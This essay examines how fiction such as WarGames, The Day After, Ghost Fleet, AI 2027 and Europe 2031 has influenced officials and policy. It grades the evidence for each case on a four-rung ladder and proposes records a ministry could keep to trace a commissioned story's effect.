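Researchers cannot randomly assign half of all presidents to read a novel. Experiments compare hundreds of readers, but a single official may decide a policy after reading a story once, in private, while a dozen colleagues are also arguing for that policy. Researchers therefore have to trace the story's influence through diaries, drafts and minutes, as historians do.

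### Four rungs of evidence

When authors claim that a story influenced policy, they may mean that an official saw it, mentioned it, ordered something because of it, or would not have given the order without it. The table below labels these claims, from weakest to strongest, "seen", "mentioned", "acted on" and "decisive". A claim of decisive influence also needs a date, because the government might eventually have done the same thing without the story. For example, a story might be the only reason a rule exists in 1984 even if the same rule would have followed in 1986.

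Officials can know a story well and still dismiss its warning, even when the warning is right. In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!", in which submarines starve Britain by sinking merchant ships. According to Discover, many British admirals scoffed at the idea that a civilised nation would do this, and German submarines began doing it the following year.

| Work | Official | Highest rung with good evidence | What would move it higher |
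|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (1983) | Ronald Reagan | Acted on: he asked his top general whether it could happen | A 1983 memo linking his question to the directive he signed later |
| *The Day After* (1983) | Ronald Reagan | Mentioned, in his diary | An order he gave because of it |
| *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | American officers and senators | Mentioned | A decision paper that gives the novel as a reason |
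| *AI 2027* (2025) | Vice President Vance | Mentioned, in an interview | A decision he explained by referring to it |
| *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a film about a missile attack on Chicago | US Missile Defense Agency | Decisive, but only for a memo rebutting it | A change in missile defence |
| *Europe 2031* (2026), a web scenario about Europe's dependence on American AI | Members of the European Parliament | Seen, according to press reports | An amendment that adopts one of its proposals |

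### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

*WarGames* reached the president through a family friendship. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had served hors d'oeuvres as a boy when the Reagans came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he says he arranged a screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

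*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan put down his cue cards and described the film's plot to 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

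Other records support the first part of this story. A White House memo by Turner and Oglesby (1983), *Attendance at Meeting with the President*, lists 16 members of Congress at a meeting on 8 June, matching the date and number that Kaplan gives, though it doesn't mention the film. In an account published before Kaplan's, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), Reagan retold the plot two days before that meeting to several Democrats who had backed his MX missile. Kaplan and the newspaper disagree about the audience, but both say Reagan set aside his script to talk about the film.

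Vessey could answer quickly because the warning was old. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned that anyone with the skills could break into a computer that people could reach from unprotected places, and look around. When Lasker and his co-writer asked Ware whether a teenager could dial into NORAD, the air-defence command, he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Vessey's question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and a longtime friend of Ware. So the president's confirmation that the film was realistic came from a friend of the man who had told the screenwriters the same thing. Ware was right, but a commissioner could easily mistake one expert's view for two independent sources.

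The step from Reagan's question to the directive is harder to establish. A CIA cover note of 7 September 1983, attached to a draft of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), traces the draft to a small group that Ken de Graffenreid, on the National Security Council staff, had convened to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, to discuss a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA). The note mentions neither the film nor the question. The timing fits Kaplan's account, but it would also fit an agency updating a six-year-old policy.

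The new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, as one would expect if the film was behind it. But CIA (1983) correspondence, which runs into February 1984, shows that the agency's deputy director got computer security removed. The NSA then produced another draft containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If the president's worry about hackers was driving the work, it is odd that his staff let computers be dropped from the draft for a time. However, according to the notes, someone named Poindexter at the National Security Council had signed the new version, so the White House may have insisted on restoring computer security.

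Real hackers were also in the news. In the summer of 1983 the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. A House subcommittee examined computer security and published a report in April 1984. The report stressed the need to revise federal guidance, according to later testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reagan signed the directive five months after the report came out.

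The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), describes a threat from foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. It doesn't mention *WarGames*, but this proves little because government papers rarely cite films. One of its instructions, to start with computers connected to telecommunications, does match the plot, since that is how the teenager in the film gets in. However, any competent engineer would have started there too.

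Reagan's question probably brought the problem to senior officials' attention sooner and may have helped get computers into the directive. It is much less likely that the government would have kept its 1977 policy without it. Yet scholars repeat the stronger claim, as when Schneider and colleagues open their wargame study by writing that the film inspired Reagan to order a major review of digital weaknesses in nuclear command and control. The published directive, from which censors cut at least one passage, covers government and private information systems in general and never mentions nuclear weapons.

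The evidence of influence on Congress is clearer. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips of *WarGames* while preparing the first federal laws against hacking, passed in 1984, and that the film was described to them as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prosecutors still use. The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting computers across the government and beyond, but Representative Jack Brooks, who didn't want a spy agency in that role, got a law passed to override it.

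### Reagan's diary and *The Day After*

Reagan saw *The Day After* six weeks before the public did. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote on 10 October that the film was powerful and "left me greatly depressed". He immediately concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. A private note made on the same day is very strong evidence, and it shows that the film moved him without changing his policy.

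His entry for 18 November supports the same conclusion. Earlier that day, Reagan had attended a briefing with Vessey and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger on what would happen in a nuclear attack, and found it sobering. He also wrote that his secretary of state would appear on ABC after the film, and that the administration would use the occasion to argue for what it was already doing. According to Gizmodo, the two entries show that Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union.

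Historians disagree about whether the film changed Reagan more slowly. On 16 January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film contributed to this change, along with the briefing on nuclear war plans and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. In her account, Reagan became more afraid of an unintended war and looked for ways to reassure Moscow.

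Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's hatred of these weapons to long before his presidency, which leaves less to attribute to a film. The *Los Angeles Times* account also puts the start of the thaw in mid-1983, before Reagan had seen *The Day After*. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans at Camp David, denies that any of them shaped policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and had reason to protect him from the charge that he based policy on movies, but the dates support Weinberg's denial.

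Both sides could be partly right. Reagan may have wanted fewer nuclear weapons for decades and still have felt more urgency after seeing the film. But the film, the briefing and the exercise all fell within about six weeks, and nobody can work out from his later behaviour how much each contributed. A story also circulated that the White House had sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with helping to bring about an arms agreement, but Meyer later said the telegram was a myth.

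### What supports the claims for *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole make much larger claims. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, they have said that *Ghost Fleet* prompted changes in training, testimony to Congress, three government investigations into American military weaknesses and a $3.6 billion unmanned-ship programme named after the book. In a 2025 interview they added that their kind of fiction had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise", but they identified neither the investments nor the officials who approved them.

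Singer's testimony is the easiest to confirm. In November 2015 he testified at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the future of warfare, with a prepared statement called "The Lessons of World War 3". So senators or their staff clearly knew about the novel's subject. But Singer had testified to a House subcommittee about drones in 2010, five years before *Ghost Fleet* came out, so the committee might have invited him even without the novel.

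The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office also converted commercial supply vessels to sail without crews, under a programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord. The name may well have come from the novel, but sailors were already calling mothballed ships a ghost fleet, and "ghost" is an obvious word for a ship with nobody aboard. In the novel, the name refers to the old warships, which have crews. The Pentagon had been working on unmanned ships since at least 2010, when its research agency began the project that produced the *Sea Hunter*.

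A shared name is weak evidence that a novel was the source of an idea, because admirers of the book can borrow its title for something they had already planned. Suppose planners who got their idea from the novel would use its name half the time, and planners who already had the idea but liked the novel would use it 40 per cent of the time. The shared name would then multiply the odds that the novel was the source by only 1.25, raising a 10 per cent chance to about 12 per cent.

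The claim about investigations could be the strongest, because investigators leave records. GAO's reports usually name the members of Congress who requested them, so if Singer and Cole gave the titles of the three reports, a researcher could ask those members what prompted their requests. A request letter that cited the novel would be enough for the "acted on" rung. The claim about a training course would need syllabuses from before and after the novel, and some evidence of who made the change.

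Even without such papers, there is reason to think *Ghost Fleet* had some effect. Singer told Discover before publication that advance copies were already circulating among senior military readers, including people who hadn't read his non-fiction. Some of them probably looked at supply contracts differently afterwards. But these readers were also hearing about China's growing navy from their own intelligence officers, and by 2018 American defence strategy had put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. An author who warns of something just before a government starts worrying about it will look influential whether or not the book had any effect.

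### Vance and *AI 2027*

The best evidence of how *AI 2027* affected a policy-maker comes from Vice President Vance himself. In May 2025, less than two months after the scenario appeared, he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the arms race. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He worried that Americans might then end up enslaved to AI controlled by China.

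That clearly puts the scenario on the "mentioned" rung. Placing it higher would require knowing what Vance thought beforehand, and his speech in Paris that February gives some idea. He told an international summit that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. Three months later he treated a pause as a question he couldn't answer, which might mean his view had shifted. But he was also answering a different question, from a friendly interviewer who had brought up loss of control in asking it.

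The administration's next steps give little support to the idea that the scenario had won him over to slowing down. In July 2025 it published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The strategy included work on testing AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers, but many people had called for that before *AI 2027*. Officials who notice a story can also turn against it, as Sriram Krishnan reportedly did in his anger over the dates.

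### *Europe 2031* and the restricted model

*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026. It follows a European Commission official who can't get her bosses to take AI seriously, and a friend who makes a fortune in Silicon Valley. At the end, Washington threatens to cut off Europe's computing power unless Europe gives up control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the world's most advanced chipmakers need. *Europe 2031* acknowledges its debt to *AI 2027* and thanks the writer Tom Chivers for turning a dry scenario into a story. Co-author Daan Juijn said the team wanted to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

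Members of the European Parliament soon read the story, and it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Guardian. That report is second-hand and gives no names, and a diplomat can use a story to open a conversation without changing position. By contrast, the dip in share prices linked to Citrini's 2028 scenario left a public record of when people acted, though not of their reasons.

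Real events then made the scenario look prophetic. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that, two days after publication, the American government demanded that Anthropic block its latest Fable model for anyone who was not a US citizen or was outside the United States. In the scenario, Europe lost access to a leading model only in 2029. The demand must have made many officials take the story more seriously, but it also gave them good reason to worry about dependence on America even if they had never read it.

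The Commission presented its plan for technological sovereignty, including a proposed law to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, a week before *Europe 2031* came out. The scenario can't have caused that proposal, but it gives researchers an unusually good baseline. If Parliament amends the law, they can compare the amended text with the original and look for ideas particular to the scenario, such as letting American companies build data centres in return for guaranteed access to their AI. A general demand for more computing power would be much weaker evidence of the scenario's influence, since the Commission was already asking for it.

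### A film the Pentagon answered

In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, released in October 2025, one nuclear missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago and the American interceptors fail to stop it. A character puts the interceptors' chance of success at 61 per cent. In an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg, the Missile Defense Agency prepared Pentagon leaders for questions about the film. The agency wrote that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade.

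Both figures are based on the test record. The system has succeeded in about six in ten of all intercept tests since 1999, while the agency counted only the four most recent, all of them hits. The defenders also knew when those tests would take place. Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the script, publicly disagreed with the agency and stood by the research behind the film.

This case is hard to place on the ladder. The memo would not have been written without the film, but its purpose was to defend existing policy, and writing it required no change to any missile. A commissioner who counts official responses would score the film as a triumph, so a claim of influence should always name the decision that was influenced. The film could also support opposite policies. If interceptors fail four times in ten, a president might want fewer nuclear missiles in the world, or might want to buy many more interceptors.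 President Trump had announced his "Golden Dome" missile shield five months before the film came out.

### Which lesson they drew

*AI 2027* divided readers in the same way. Some were encouraged that a vice president would even consider a pause. Others thought his answer showed that the scenario had failed, because he had come away worrying about China. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors aren't recommending what it describes and hope it doesn't happen.

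Vance's reading is understandable, though. The rivalry with China drives much of the plot, and even in the slowdown ending only the Americans get their AI under control. An official could reasonably conclude that the United States needs a bigger lead so that it can slow down later without falling behind. But a government that adopts this view has to race now, and China has strong reason to do the same. If the story was meant to make readers favour an agreement, it needed to devote more of its plot to one, as the same team's *AI 2040: Plan A* did a year later.

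*Ghost Fleet* has a similar problem. Singer and Cole reject the Chinese officer's reading of it as a case for a build-up, yet the successes they list include billion-dollar investments and a fleet of unmanned ships. They would presumably argue that a build-up might prevent the war, but an officer in Beijing who sees the ships can't see that intention. They say that even an American professor took them for techno-optimists who thought machines would decide the next war, when they had meant to warn against misplaced faith in technology.

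Critics of this fiction argue that it inflates threats and turns the rival into a stock villain. William Le Queux's spy fiction is a good example, since it influenced policy more clearly than most novels have, partly by exaggerating the threat. In 1909 he followed his invasion novel with *Spies of the Kaiser*, and readers wrote to him about suspicious Germans they had seen. Christopher Andrew's official history of MI5, *The Defence of the Realm* (2009), describes how such reports reached James Edmonds, the War Office's head of counter-espionage, who used them to persuade a government committee that Britain was full of German spies. The committee recommended a new secret service, which became MI5 and MI6. Germany did have agents in Britain, but far fewer than the committee believed.

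Singer and Cole reply that they did their research. They say they drew on Chinese military doctrine and Communist Party messaging, as well as their own "gut instincts", when they judged in 2012 that great-power rivalry was coming. Later events have supported that judgement. But that doesn't fully answer the charge, because a writer can be right that two countries will become rivals and still exaggerate how eager one of them is to attack. An author who wants to avoid this can give the rival government a character who argues against the war and nearly wins the argument.

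Stereotyping one's own side can also do damage. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Schaefer that *Europe 2031* unfairly shows Commission officials as out of touch with AI. Those officials are the people it most needs to persuade. Other critics agree about the danger but reject the proposed remedy. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thinks that investing public money alongside American companies would give Europe a false sense of security. Juijn replies that few European firms can build data centres at the necessary scale, and that Europe could at least cut the power to American data centres on its own soil. A reader frightened by the ending might accept his plan without noticing that it is a separate argument from the warning.

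### How stories become experience

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that people learn about world politics from fiction in much the same way as from real events, which may explain why officials treat such stories as evidence. People may later draw on a scene from a novel almost as if they remembered it. These synthetic experiences can change a belief, strengthen an existing one, or displace knowledge from better sources. Few officials have lived through a nuclear crisis or a war between great powers, so most have no experience of their own to compare with the fiction.

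Their main example is Tom Clancy. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan telephoned Margaret Thatcher and recommended *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. According to the British note of the call, he said it gave an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy. The call shows that he took the novel seriously as a source, even though he had the CIA to inform him and had just spent two days with the Soviet leader. It doesn't show that he would have negotiated differently without the novel. The theory makes that hard to establish, because a novel that strengthens an existing belief leaves behaviour looking the same.

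The theory also implies that simply asking officials what influenced them is unreliable. People who forget that an idea came from a novel will sincerely deny that the novel had any effect, and others will credit a favourite book with an idea they already had.

Charli Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, points out that scholars often assert that popular culture affects global policy but rarely observe it happening. She addressed part of this problem by interviewing leading advocates of a ban on fully autonomous weapons and attending key events in their campaign. This is a better method than inferring influence from the fact that *The Terminator* came out before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, because an observer can hear who brings up a film, for what purpose and how the room reacts. The interviews still need checking against older documents, because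 campaigners who want diplomats to take them seriously have a motive to play down science fiction, just as novelists have a motive to play it up.

### Records to keep from the first day

The CIA notes about Reagan's directive are useful because an official wrote them at the time, for colleagues, and wasn't trying to prove anything about a film. But the cover note from September 1983 became public only in 2007. A commissioner who starts early can collect better evidence and get it sooner.

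Suppose the European defence ministry now wants its satellite story to change a rule as well as teach a class. The new rule would require planners to find out whether a satellite serves the enemy's nuclear forces before they put it on a target list. The ministry has four regional commands, each of which can propose changes to the rules. It could keep these records:

| When | Record | What it helps to show |
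|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the story | The current rule, every draft revision, and a list of people already asking for the change | Whether the idea was already on its way |
| The same week | A sealed page from each of ten senior officers, saying what they would do about the rule today and why | What they thought without the story |
| On delivery | Who received the story, who opened it, and who also had a briefing from the author | Whether the right people saw it, and what else they heard |
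| At each meeting on the rule | Minutes taken by someone outside the project, including objections | Who mentioned the story, and whether it was a reason or a decoration |
| Whenever the rule changes | Dated drafts, with the name of whoever made each change | When the idea entered, and through whom |
| Throughout | A log of other causes, such as a real attack on a satellite or a new minister | What might have changed the rule anyway |
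| Within two weeks of a decision | Interviews with supporters, opponents and someone who never read the story | Which lesson each of them drew |

The author can help by putting one distinctive, useful detail in the story. The tired major might insist that two people from different services sign off the satellite check. If the same requirement turns up in a draft, and nobody had suggested it before, it probably came from the story. A catchy name for the check would be weaker evidence, for the same reason as the name of the ships.

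Someone other than the story's author should keep these records. The contract should say who may see them and when, because a ministry embarrassed by the result will be tempted to classify it. The records should also include uses of the story that nobody wanted, such as an officer citing it to argue for striking enemy satellites before the enemy can rely on them.

The ministry can also stagger the release, as a publisher could with *Pacific Storm*, by sending the story to two of the four commands, chosen at random, six months before the others. Four commands are far too few for a statistical test, and officers talk to colleagues in other commands. But if a command still waiting for the story proposes the same check, and nobody there has heard about the story, the ministry will know that the rule could have changed without it.
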